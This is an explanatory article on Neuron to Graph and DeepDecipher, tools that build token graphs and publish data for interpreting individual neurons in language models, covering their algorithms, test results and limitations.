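# Neuron to Graph and DeepDecipher, two tools for interpreting neurons in language models

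## How single neurons were read by hand, and the hackathon project of 2022

Neuron to Graph (N2G) and DeepDecipher are tools for finding what individual neurons in a language model respond to. N2G represents one neuron's behaviour as a small graph of words and word pieces. DeepDecipher is a website and programming interface that publishes these graphs beside other data on the same neurons. Alex Foote, Neel Nanda, Esben Kran, Ioannis Konstas, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez published N2G in spring 2023, and Albert Garde, Kran and Barez published DeepDecipher that October. Foote, Kran, Garde and Barez worked with Apart Research, an AI safety research lab. Both are tools for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into parts that a person can understand.

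### What a neuron outputs

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The models discussed here are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers (a vector) and update it layer by layer. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's vector separately and hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters.

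An MLP layer is a row of neurons, and every neuron does the same short calculation with different weights. It multiplies the token's vector r, entry by entry, with a list of input weights w, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function f:

a = f(w · r)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that token. The layer then multiplies a by a second list of weights and adds the product to the token's vector, where later layers can use it. A neuron has one activation per token, and on most tokens it is far below the neuron's maximum. In GPT-style models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation on the fifth token depends only on the first five.

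Researchers can learn very little about a neuron's role from the weights alone. With image models, they can synthesise an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible, which often makes its role clear. This is harder with text because tokens are discrete, so a word can't be adjusted gradually. Researchers mostly use a simpler method for language models. They run the model over a large body of text, keep the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common.

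### Neuroscope

In 2022 Nanda, who had worked on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, put such top-activating examples online in a database called Neuroscope, with a page for every neuron. Each page shows the 20 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, that activate the neuron most strongly. According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), the database covers 25 models, including four versions of GPT-2, three Pythia models and a range of small models that Nanda had trained. Nanda found the examples by running each model on text similar to its training data. The text totaled 9 billion tokens for models trained on the web collection OpenWebText, 2 billion for those trained on the Pile (a mixed collection of web pages, papers, books and code), and 1.7 billion for those trained on web text and Python code.

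Some neurons look very specific on these pages. For example, neuron 456 in one of the single-layer models activates on "the" after "love", in what seem to be comments on arts and crafts blogs.

Readings like that are easy to get slightly wrong. A person may label a neuron "cutlery" when it responds only to forks, or "romance novels" when it responds to any fiction and the dataset happened to be full of romances. Automated descriptions can be wrong in the same way. For *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons*, an entry to a later interpretability hackathon, Lo scraped Neuroscope and used a program to generate short descriptions of neurons. A judge liked the project but pointed out that the description of neuron 134 in layer 6 of an eight-layer model was far too broad. The neuron activates on the "1" in "Page: 1" in one particular document format.

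### Labour, mixed neurons and an illusion

Hand-reading is also slow. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested their method on a model that is tiny by current standards, with six MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each. That makes 18,432 neurons and 368,640 Neuroscope texts. Reading each text for one minute would take more than 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work, and the resulting impressions would be hard to score.

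Some neurons have no single meaning to find, however long one spends reading them by hand. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron in an image model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They call such neurons polysemantic and found them especially common in language models. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more that are almost at right angles. If each feature has its own direction and most features are absent from any given text, the overlaps rarely do harm. As a result, a feature's direction usually runs across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed the idea further that September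 in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In 2022 superposition was still a hypothesis, though the favoured one.

The examples that most strongly activate a neuron may not reveal that it is polysemantic, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a Google language model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. The team searched 164,246 sentences from a collection of Quora questions for those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in layer 12. When they repeated the experiment on the same unmodified model with a different dataset, they found a different pattern. One BERT neuron seemed to be about song lyrics in a set of trivia questions, about historical events or opening dates on Wikipedia, and about taking objects out of a container in books. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a consistent pattern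 and misunderstood the neuron.

According to Nanda, several features activate the same neuron with different strengths, and examples of the strongest one in a dataset fill the top of the list. Suppose lyrics activate a neuron at 5 and containers activate it at 3. In any dataset with enough lyrics, containers never reach the top 20.

Ranking over the model's own training data, as Neuroscope does, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, since a feature the model learned ought to appear there somewhere. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that predict one particular next token, similarly drew its prompts from at least two parts of the Pile, but still acknowledged that the illusion could return if a neuron peaked in only one kind of text. A rare behaviour can also be missed within a single dataset. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with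 Neuron Embeddings*, found a neuron in GPT-2 Small whose common behaviour outnumbered a second, rare one by almost 50 to 1 among its strong examples. At that ratio, a random sample of 20 would miss the rare behaviour about two times in three. N2G and DeepDecipher both start from top-activating examples, so they share this weakness, as Garde and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why the test models use SoLU

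Foote's hackathon entry and the N2G papers all worked on small models with an unusual activation function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, Nanda among them, had designed it at Anthropic to make neurons easier to read. In an ordinary MLP layer each neuron's activation depends on its own input alone. SoLU makes the neurons of a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

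Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer, and softmax turns that list into positive shares that add up to one, with nearly all of the total going to the largest inputs. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal concentrated on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes almost unchanged, while a signal spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size on each neuron. The function therefore favours features that are represented by single neurons.

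In blinded tests by Elhage and colleagues, the share of neurons about which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, with a smaller gain in their largest models. The improvement is real but limited, because a quick, clear hypothesis is good evidence that a neuron responds strongly to something, but much weaker evidence that it responds to nothing else.

On its own, SoLU also made a model perform like one 30 to 50% smaller. The team recovered the loss by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales the layer's output to a standard size, but they soon suspected that this step was partly reversing SoLU's effect. SoLU shrinks faint signals spread over many neurons, but these can grow back when LayerNorm scales everything up. Some features become readable while others become harder to find than before. Two years later, Foote stated more firmly that SoLU had pushed polysemanticity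 into other neurons and into LayerNorm without eliminating it.

The choice was still sensible for a first test of a new tool. Foote and colleagues called SoLU models an ideal test bed because more of their neurons represent a single feature. They warned that N2G might capture less in ordinary models, so its scores on this model were obtained under favourable conditions. Even their SoLU model had some mixed neurons. One responded to a Dutch phrase containing "de betrokken", to the English "a fun, over the top" and to a Swedish phrase, with no evident link between them.

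### The hackathon entry of November 2022

N2G grew out of Foote's project at a weekend interpretability hackathon, *Investigating Neuron Behaviour via Dataset Example Pruning and Local Search*. Apart Research hosted the hackathon with Kran and Nanda from 11 to 13 November 2022, online and at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. Apart Research's event page, *The Interpretability Hackathon*, lists 25 entries. Participants rated each other's work, and Nanda and Kran made the final choice of four winners, including Foote's project.

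Foote's idea was to experiment on the examples rather than just read them. A Neuroscope text runs to 1,024 tokens, of which only a handful may matter. The program first extracted the core sentence of an example, then removed words one at a time to find the shortest string that kept a similar pattern and strength of activation, which Foote called a minimal activating example. It then used BERT to generate likely substitutes for each word in that string and measured the neuron's activation on every variant. Comparing the variants that kept the activation high with those that didn't revealed more about the neuron than looking only at the ones that did.

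The published case is neuron 1794 in layer 3 of an eight-layer SoLU model. The strings look like the markup that attaches an image file to a figure in a scientific article:

| String | Activation |
|---|---|
| `.](bjc201156f1){#fig1` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1)fig1` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1]fig1` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1){#;` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1){#}` | 2.90 |
| `(bjc201256f1){#fig1` | 0.04 |
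| `#bjc201256f1){#fig1` | 0.05 |
| `.](\\){#fig1` | 0.03 |
| `.](thumb){#fig1` | 0.02 |

Removing the full stop and square bracket at the front lowers the activation from 2.90 to 0.04, and replacing the file name with "thumb" lowers it to 0.02. So the neuron activates strongly only when the text has both the opening punctuation and something like that file name, which would be hard to guess from 20 long texts full of similar markup.

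Nanda, who was a judge, called the project "really awesome" and a valuable addition to top-activating examples. Nanda also liked the use of BERT and the automation, and offered to talk about turning the project into a sturdier tool. Nanda's main criticism was that trimming or rewriting the text after the peak activation is "totally meaningless", because later tokens in a GPT-style model cannot affect an earlier activation.

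The table supports this. Its five high scores are identical to two decimal places, although the strings end quite differently. The neuron probably peaks before the strings diverge, so the edits could not affect the scores. If so, those rows don't show whether the neuron tolerates different endings, though they could easily be misread as showing that it does. The four low scores are informative because those edits changed the text at or before the peak. BERT made the mistake easy to make because it reads in both directions and will suggest a substitute anywhere in a string, including after the peak.

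Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) made the correction in the first N2G paper, published that April. They found the pivot token, the one with the highest activation, and discarded the sentences after it because those cannot affect the neuron. They kept the rest of the hackathon design, which cut the example down and then varied it with BERT. They also added a step that merged the results into a graph that can predict activations on new text.

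### Who did what

Foote entered the hackathon alone and is first author of both N2G papers. The work built on Nanda's Neuroscope examples, SoLU models, and TransformerLens, the software library the April paper uses to read activations. Kran co-hosted and judged the hackathon and is an author of both N2G papers and *DeepDecipher*.

Barez's role is less clear. After the hackathon, the organisers thanked Barez in a list that ends with "other jam site organizers", which suggests that Barez ran one of the local sites. The April paper credits Foote and Barez with equal contribution, and the longer paper of May 2023 credits both with "significant contribution", but these credits don't show how they divided the work. Konstas, of Heriot-Watt University, co-wrote both papers, and Cohen, of the University of Edinburgh, co-wrote the second. Foote and colleagues thank Michelle Lo, whose hackathon entry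 had scraped Neuroscope, for help with the literature review, and the researcher Mor Geva for encouraging the idea.

*DeepDecipher* lists Garde and Kran as equal contributors and Barez as third author. Foote is not an author, but Garde and colleagues thank Foote for continued help with integrating N2G into the website.

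## Neuron to Graph in spring 2023, its algorithm and test results

Neuron to Graph (N2G) takes a neuron and some of its top-activating examples and builds a graph, a collection of short token patterns, each with a predicted activation. Foote and colleagues presented it at a workshop of ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference. In a longer paper in May 2023, they extended the test from a sample of neurons to a whole model. The two papers use nearly the same procedure, but a few differences change what a graph predicts.

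### From a long text to a few tokens

N2G starts at an example's pivot token, where the activation peaks. It deletes everything before the pivot, measures the activation again, and puts the earlier tokens back one at a time, nearest first. It stops when the activation on the pivot is at least half of what it was in the full text:

activation in shortened text / activation in full text ≥ 0.5

This example of pruning uses invented numbers for a neuron that activates on "except", like one in layer 1 of the test model. In the full text, the activation on "except" is 4.0. With nothing before "except", it is only 0.6, so N2G restores the preceding token, "everyone". This raises the activation to 3.0, three quarters of the original, and pruning stops.

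N2G then measures token importance. It replaces each token in the shortened text with a special padding token, one at a time, and records the share of the activation that is lost:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked / activation with the token present)

A score of 0 means masking the token doesn't change the activation, and a score of 1 means the activation disappears. If masking "everyone" lowers the activation on "except" from 3.0 to 0.6, the importance of "everyone" is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. The April paper sets the threshold at 0.75, so "everyone" counts as important. Context tokens below the threshold become wildcards.

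The May paper inverts this ratio, putting the masked activation in the denominator. With the same numbers, the formula would give 1 − 3.0/0.6 = −4, so the token the neuron depends on most would get the lowest score. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the explanation beside the formula fits the April version.

Pruning and importance use different thresholds, so pruning can keep a word that N2G then treats as unimportant. Suppose the activations had been 4.8 in the full text, 2.2 for "except" alone and 2.9 with one more word. Pruning would keep that word, because the activation has to pass 2.4, half its full-text value. But the word's importance is only 1 − 2.2/2.9 = 0.24, so N2G would turn it into a wildcard and predict that the neuron fires on "except" after any word. Foote and colleagues warn that the graphs may over-generalise, and neurons that add up several weak clues seem especially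 likely to cause this.

### Trying other words

A handful of examples will contain only some of the contexts that activate a neuron. To find more, N2G masks each important context token and has BERT propose likely replacements. The May version uses DistilBERT, a smaller model that runs 60% faster with similar accuracy. N2G then measures the neuron's activation on each new text and keeps the text if the pivot retains at least half its activation:

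activation in new text / activation in shortened text ≥ 0.5

In the example, "everyone except" scores 3.0. N2G keeps "everybody except" because it scores 2.8, and drops "chairs except" because it scores 0.3.

The April version has no such filter at this stage. It accepts any replacement to which BERT assigns a high enough probability, and the graph-building step later ignores tokens whose activation is below half of the neuron's recorded maximum.

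The May version, as Foote and colleagues describe it, replaces only tokens before the pivot. It can therefore reveal that "everybody" works as well as "everyone", but not that the neuron also activates on "excluding". Each example contributes one pivot, so a graph built from ten examples has at most ten different activating tokens. In the April version, one example can contribute several, because every token in the shortened text that passes the activation threshold gets its own place in the graph.

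### Building the graph and using it to predict

N2G stores the results in a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. It enters them backwards, starting with the activating token and continuing with the token before it. At the end of each path it records the normalised activation. If the highest activation on record for this neuron is 5.0, the two paths in the example end in 3.0/5.0 = 0.60 and 2.8/5.0 = 0.56:

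```
except
├── everyone   → 0.60
└── everybody  → 0.56
```

To predict the activation on a token in new text, N2G looks for that token at the top of the trie. If it finds the token, it checks the earlier tokens in reverse order against the next steps of the path. A wildcard matches any single token. If N2G reaches the end of a path, it returns the stored value, and if no path matches, it returns 0. In "we invited everyone except Tom", the prediction is 0.60 on "except" and 0 on the other tokens. In "nobody except Tom", the trie has no path for "nobody", so the prediction is 0 on every token, even if the real neuron activates.

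The stored values tend to be too low because they come from the shortened text. In its full context, "except" had a normalised activation of 4.0/5.0 = 0.80, but the graph predicts 0.60. If pruning had stopped at an activation of 2.2, the stored value would be 0.44, below the tests' firing threshold of 0.5, and the graph would miss a firing even in the text N2G built it from.

Several paths can match the same text. In the April paper, N2G returns the value from the longest matching path, and in the May paper it returns the highest value among the matching paths. The choice hardly matters for the April tries, because they contain only activations above half the maximum, so any match is a predicted firing. The May tries can contain weaker activations. If "everyone except" matches a short path with 0.60 and a longer, more specific path with 0.40, the April rule would predict no firing and the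 May rule would predict one. Neither paper gives a reason for the change.

N2G draws the trie as a graph for people to read. It leaves out the wildcards and merges identical tokens that are at the same distance from the activating token in the trie. Activating tokens are red and context tokens are blue, with brighter shades for higher activation or importance. The graph makes some structures easy to spot. For example, one neuron in the April paper needs the token "out" but doesn't activate on it. Its graph shows many earlier tokens leading to "out", which leads to two activating tokens.

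The merging can mislead, though. If the trie contains "ran out of" and "sold out in", the drawing connects both "ran" and "sold" to "out", and "out" to both "of" and "in". A reader would reasonably conclude that "ran out in" also activates the neuron, although the trie has no such path. The published scores measure the accuracy of the trie, not of a person's reading of the drawing.

### Results on a whole model

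For the May test, Foote and colleagues built a graph for each of the 18,432 neurons in a six-layer SoLU model. This took about 48 hours, or roughly nine seconds per neuron, on a single Tesla T4, a modest data-centre GPU. They randomly split each neuron's 20 Neuroscope texts, built the graph from ten and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing on a token if its normalised activation was above 0.5.

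The researchers compared N2G with two lookup tables made from the same ten texts as the graph. The single-token table stores the highest activation seen on each token. The 5-token table does the same but also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Single-token lookup F1 | 5-token lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
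| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The figures are averages over the neurons in a layer. Foote and colleagues computed F1 for each neuron before averaging, so the average F1 can be lower than the average precision and recall would suggest. The scores cover firings only, because a graph that never predicted a firing would still be right about almost every token. The April paper reported a pilot on 50 random neurons per layer, in which F1 fell from 0.74 in layer 0 to 0.42 in layer 5.

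The single-token table shows how well the token alone predicts when a neuron fires. It finds most firings, with a recall of 0.89 in layer 0 and 0.81 in layer 5, but its precision is only 0.45 and 0.20. The context in N2G's graphs raises precision by 0.17 to 0.28, depending on the layer, though recall is somewhat lower.

The 5-token table shows the opposite pattern. It is usually right when it predicts a firing, with a precision of 0.97 in layer 0 and 0.86 in layer 5. But it finds only 13% of firings in layer 0 and 26% in layer 5, because it requires an exact repeat of context that mostly doesn't matter. N2G finds far more firings by ignoring irrelevant tokens. Foote and colleagues take its lower precision as a sign that it doesn't fully capture the context a neuron needs.

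N2G has the best F1 in every layer. By layer 5, its margin over the better table has shrunk to 0.09, and on average more than six in ten of the firings it predicts are false. Its output there is closer to a list of leads to check than to a description of the neuron.

### Why later layers are harder

Neurons in early layers mostly respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts. A typical layer 0 graph in the April paper has a few activating tokens, which either need one of a few specific tokens before them or need no preceding token. A layer 3 graph in the same paper is much larger, and its phrases all relate to software licensing.

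Foote and colleagues took 100 neurons from each layer and gradually removed the context before the pivot. Neurons in later layers also needed much more context to activate, on average. One layer 4 neuron responds to "category: reptiles" if the token "idae" occurs earlier, as it might in "Gekkonidae", the scientific name of a gecko family. The distance between "idae" and "category: reptiles" varies from text to text.

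Foote and colleagues present this neuron as a success because the graph shows both parts and leaves out the distance. But in the trie, each wildcard stands for exactly one token, so a path matches "idae" only at a distance that occurred in the examples. Predictions for such a neuron will therefore miss many firings even when the graph looks right.

A method without exact matching had similar trouble, so exact matching isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, also from May 2023, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 in plain English. The method worked poorly on larger models, and OpenAI thought this might be because later layers are harder to explain. In *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) also observe that the scores fall with depth, and add that OpenAI's descriptions came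 from the top 20 texts for each neuron. Both methods may therefore use too few examples to capture varied behaviour.

### What the test leaves out

The ten test texts come from the same top 20 as the ten that N2G learns from, so they show how well a graph predicts the neuron in the texts that activate it most. Precision can be very different in ordinary text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ten test texts contain 10,000 tokens and 20 firings. The graph predicts all 20 and raises 10 false alarms, so its precision is 20/30, or 0.67. Then suppose a million tokens of ordinary text contain 10 firings. If the graph again predicts every firing and raises one false alarm per thousand tokens, it will raise 1,000 false alarms, and its precision will drop to about 0.01. The real rate of false alarms might be much lower in ordinary text, where the activating tokens are probably rarer, but the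 test doesn't measure it.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed how a similar choice of texts had inflated the scores of OpenAI's descriptions. OpenAI scored each description on five top-activating texts and five random ones. If a neuron activates only on "2000" but is described as activating on "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake does not lower the score unless "2001" happens to be in one of the random texts.

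Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions that OpenAI's method had scored at 0.8 or higher, using sentences written to fit each description and other texts that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Among these 300, OpenAI's score was almost unrelated to F1, with a correlation of −0.1. The figures aren't comparable with N2G's, since the model was different and any activation above zero counted as active. But nobody wrote sentences to fit the N2G graphs, so mistakes like the "2001" one could be common in them.

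Later work supports the choice of F1 itself. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring neuron descriptions in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They randomly made correct descriptions too broad or too narrow and checked whether the score fell. F1 reliably fell in both cases. Recall alone never fell when a description was too broad, and precision alone often didn't fall when one was too narrow.

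Oikarinen and colleagues also found that correlation caught over 99% of the overly broad descriptions when they used all the data, but only 60% when half of the sample came from the highest activations. N2G's test uses only top-activating texts. Each text also contains hundreds of tokens on which the neuron is inactive, which makes the sample less skewed, but those tokens all come from the kinds of text that activate the neuron most.

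The test texts also overlap with the ten build texts. Every firing that the 5-token table finds comes at the end of a six-token string that was already in the build texts. These firings make up about a quarter of all firings in layer 5. Foote and colleagues attribute the rise in that layer to neurons that need longer and more specific context, but repeated boilerplate in the training data could also produce it. Either way, some of N2G's correct predictions are probably on strings repeated from the build texts.

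N2G also leaves out weak activations, as Foote and colleagues say. It treats a neuron at 40% of its maximum activation as not firing. Recent work on other models suggests that this leaves out a lot. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter on any one token. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, they kept the most active 7.8% of neurons in selected parts of one large model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. For the same rise in error, inneratom-ai had to keep 21.5% of neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model and 37.9% in the smallest. If a model needs a fifth of its neurons on each token, then the average neuron matters on a fifth of tokens, but it fires in N2G's sense on very few. Most of the activations that such a model relies on are therefore probably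 too weak to count in a test like N2G's.

The SoLU model was also an easy case because it had fewer polysemantic neurons than usual. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give some reason to worry less about ordinary neurons. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

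That doesn't help N2G much, because N2G looks at what activates a neuron. One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons adds "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. Judged by its inputs, the neuron would look polysemantic. N2G would probably miss both uses, because the neuron adds "John" through negative activations and N2G starts from the highest positive ones.

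### Exact tokens and the proposed remedies

A neuron graph lists words without expressing what they have in common. If a neuron responds to city names, the graph will contain only the cities in the examples used to build it and predict nothing for the rest. "Everyone" and "everyone" are also different tokens. Foote and colleagues found that N2G worked better for neurons that respond to syntax than for those that respond to meaning. One of their clearest graphs is for a neuron that responds to "if" statements with closing brackets in program code, where the same few symbols recur in the same order. They suggested that N2G could be especially useful for models that write code.

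Foote and colleagues expected these problems to grow in larger models. They proposed using more examples for each neuron and a wider range of substitutions. They also suggested matching tokens by meaning, for instance by comparing their embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent them.

More examples should improve recall, since even the single-token table misses more firings in later layers. They would help precision less, and precision falls further, from 0.67 to 0.38. N2G stores only patterns that activate the neuron. When it finds that "chairs except" scores 0.3, it discards the result, and the trie cannot record an exception. The May rule returns the highest matching value, so a new path can add a predicted firing but never remove one. Matching by meaning would make each path apply to more texts, so it could add false alarms too.

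A lower importance threshold would address false alarms more directly, because the graph would keep more of the context, but the graph would also match fewer new texts. Foote and colleagues published scores for only one setting, so we don't know how much this would reduce recall.

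## Searching the graphs, and the DeepDecipher website of October 2023

With a graph for each of the 18,432 neurons in the six-layer model, Foote and colleagues could look for neurons with a particular property instead of examining them one by one. They could search for neurons whose graphs had a given token among the activating tokens, the context tokens, or both. For example, searching for "everyone" as context and "except" as the activating token finds the layer 1 neuron with that pattern. Searching Neuroscope's texts for context words would be much less useful, because most tokens in a 1,024-token text have no effect on the neuron.

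### A neuron for repeated sequences

In one search, Foote and colleagues looked for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as an activating token. They found many neurons that activate on repeated tokens. One responds to a wide variety of unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a repeating sequence such as "ab...ab".

Language models use such repetition to predict text. If "abc" has occurred and "ab" occurs again, "c" is a likely next token. Earlier research had found attention components, called induction heads, that find where a sequence last occurred and make the same continuation more likely. Foote and colleagues think their neuron is also involved in continuing repeated sequences. They did not check whether it receives its signal from induction heads, or whether the model continues repeated sequences less well without it.

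A person can see the rule in this neuron's graph, but the graph cannot represent it, because N2G stores specific tokens rather than relations like "the same token as before". If the examples contain a repeated "ab" and a repeated "xy", the graph does not predict activation for a repeated "pq". The graph helped the researchers find the neuron, but it would probably miss most of the neuron's activations in new text.

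### Pairs of similar neurons

Foote and colleagues also compared every neuron with every other, about 170 million pairs in total. For each pair, they measured the overlap between the two graphs' context tokens and between their activating tokens. Both overlaps were above 90% in 60 pairs. In one of these pairs, a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 have identical graphs.

Foote and colleagues describe these two neurons' behaviour as identical, but they compared only the graphs. The neurons may still differ in their weaker activations, which N2G leaves out, or in what they add to the model's output, which N2G does not cover.

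Foote and colleagues propose two explanations for such pairs but test neither. One is superposition, which spreads a feature across several neurons. The other is dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step. A model trained this way does better if it keeps an important feature in more than one neuron, because losing one then does little harm. They do not say whether this model was trained with dropout.

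These pairs look more like duplication than superposition, because their graphs are nearly identical. A neuron in superposition takes part in many features, so two neurons that share one feature would usually differ in the others, and their graphs would overlap only partly. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without, and count the pairs in each.

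The pairs could matter for controlling a model. Switching off a neuron that contributes to toxic output may hardly change the output if other neurons do the same job. Foote and colleagues suggest using graph comparison to find all of these neurons and switch them off together, though they did not try this.

### Mixed neurons and import statements

The graph of the polysemantic neuron that responds to a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase has three disconnected parts, one for each phrase. Foote and colleagues suggest that this separation could make polysemantic neurons easier to interpret, but say the idea needs more experiments.

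Disconnected parts in a neuron's graph suggest, but don't prove, that the neuron is polysemantic. Because N2G matches exact tokens, the graph for a neuron that responds to city names could have one part for "Paris" and another for "Oslo", although the neuron represents a single concept. Two unrelated behaviours could also be connected in the graph because they share a token. A person still has to judge whether the parts represent the same concept.

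Foote and colleagues also searched for neurons that respond to import statements, the lines of a program that load other code. They found many, in several programming languages. Two neurons in layer 2 respond to the basic syntax of these statements, one in Go and one in Python. A neuron in layer 4 responds to imports of widely used Python packages.

The layer 4 neuron might combine several earlier neurons that each respond to one package. In that case, its graph should contain theirs, and a program could search the whole model for graphs contained in others. Foote and colleagues propose this as a way to find simple circuits, groups of neurons that perform a task together. But matching graphs would only produce candidates. To show that one neuron feeds another, researchers would have to examine the weights between them or change one neuron's activation and observe the other.

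### Graphs or descriptions in English

On 9 May 2023, a few weeks before the longer N2G paper, OpenAI published its method for describing neurons in English. GPT-4 reads texts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description, such as "references to movies, characters, and entertainment". It then uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on a set of texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

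OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also found that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and that most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting.

Foote and colleagues accept that natural-language descriptions of neurons can be very useful, but argue that graphs are better for further automated analysis. A program can find every graph that contains "import" by matching the token. To find every relevant description, it would also have to recognise phrases such as "loading a library". Two neurons are also easier to compare using lists of tokens than using differently worded sentences.

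Unlike a graph, a description can name a concept. "Days of the week" covers all seven days even if only three appear in the examples, while a graph would list only those three. This helps if the neuron responds to all seven. Huang and colleagues tested a GPT-2 XL neuron that had this description, and it activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. A graph would be less likely to overstate which days the neuron responds to.

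English is also ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, so a description may need its own explanation. A path in a trie has only one meaning, though the drawing can mislead.

Neither format explains what a neuron does for the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and its description and graph would be the same in either case.

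Huang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the described neurons affect the model's answers. For a neuron said to represent years, they used a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its activation on a prompt about a different year. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to match the other prompt's year. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their descriptions implied. Foote and colleagues did not run a comparable test on their graphs.

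### What DeepDecipher offered

Garde and colleagues published DeepDecipher in October 2023 and presented it as a poster at a workshop on explainable AI at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The website shows N2G graphs, Neuroscope's top-activating texts and the descriptions OpenAI generated with GPT-4. It has a page for each model, layer and neuron.

The same data is available through an API, which lets programs request it. A request specifies the model, the kind of data, the layer and the neuron, and the server returns a record in JSON, a structured text format. Neuroscope offered only web pages, so a program had to extract the data from the page's code. With DeepDecipher, a researcher could collect the texts for thousands of neurons with a few lines of Python.

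DeepDecipher also has a token search based on the N2G graphs. It can return the neurons that activate on a token and those that need the token as context. A search for both kinds of neuron returned 1,976 results for "the", 254 for "he", 126 for "she" and 4 for "dream".

Its similarity score measures how many tokens two graphs share. Garde and colleagues define it as the "two-way maximum proportion of overlapping nodes", which seems to mean that they calculate the share of each graph's tokens that also appear in the other, then take the larger share. If all 4 tokens of one graph appear in another graph of 20 tokens, the shares are 4/4 and 4/20, so the score is 1, the highest possible. On this reading, the score is good for finding a neuron whose behaviour is part of another's, but a high score does not mean that two neurons are alike.

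Developers can also run DeepDecipher on their own computers, so a company could use it with a private model. The README in the code repository explains how to set up a small local version with Neuroscope data for a one-layer model.

At publication, the three kinds of data covered very different numbers of models:

| Data | Models covered | Neurons in those models |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope texts | 25 | about 1.1 million |
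| GPT-4 descriptions | 2 (GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL) | about 344,000 |
| N2G graphs | 1 (the six-layer SoLU model trained on the Pile) | 18,432 |

The neuron totals come from adding up the model sizes in the README. Fewer than 2% of the neurons had graphs. Search and similarity depend on graphs, so they worked for only one model. No model had both graphs and GPT-4 descriptions, so visitors could not compare the two for the same neuron. That comparison would have been a good way to judge the argument for graphs.

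Garde and colleagues expected to add graphs for the other models very soon and thanked the Technical University of Denmark for computing time to produce them. The README includes a sample record for a GPT-2 XL neuron with a graph score of 0.56 and a GPT-4 score of 0.43. The October paper lists no graphs for GPT-2 XL, so the record may only illustrate the planned format.

### Testing the case studies

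Garde and colleagues illustrate the search with three short case studies on the six-layer model:

| Search | Neurons found | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "hello", "hola" | 7, 0 | The training data was filtered for English |
| "love", "happy", "sad", "hate", "morose" | 20, 9, 5, 3, 0 | The counts indicate how specifically the model represents emotions |
| "apple" | 8, of which 5 concern the company, 2 the fruit, and 1 is unclear | The model distinguishes the two meanings |

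The zeros are weak evidence because the search accepts only single tokens. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. If it splits "morose" into "mor" and "ose", the search returns 0 no matter how many neurons respond to the word. The same applies to "hola". Garde and colleagues do not say whether either word is a single token in this model.

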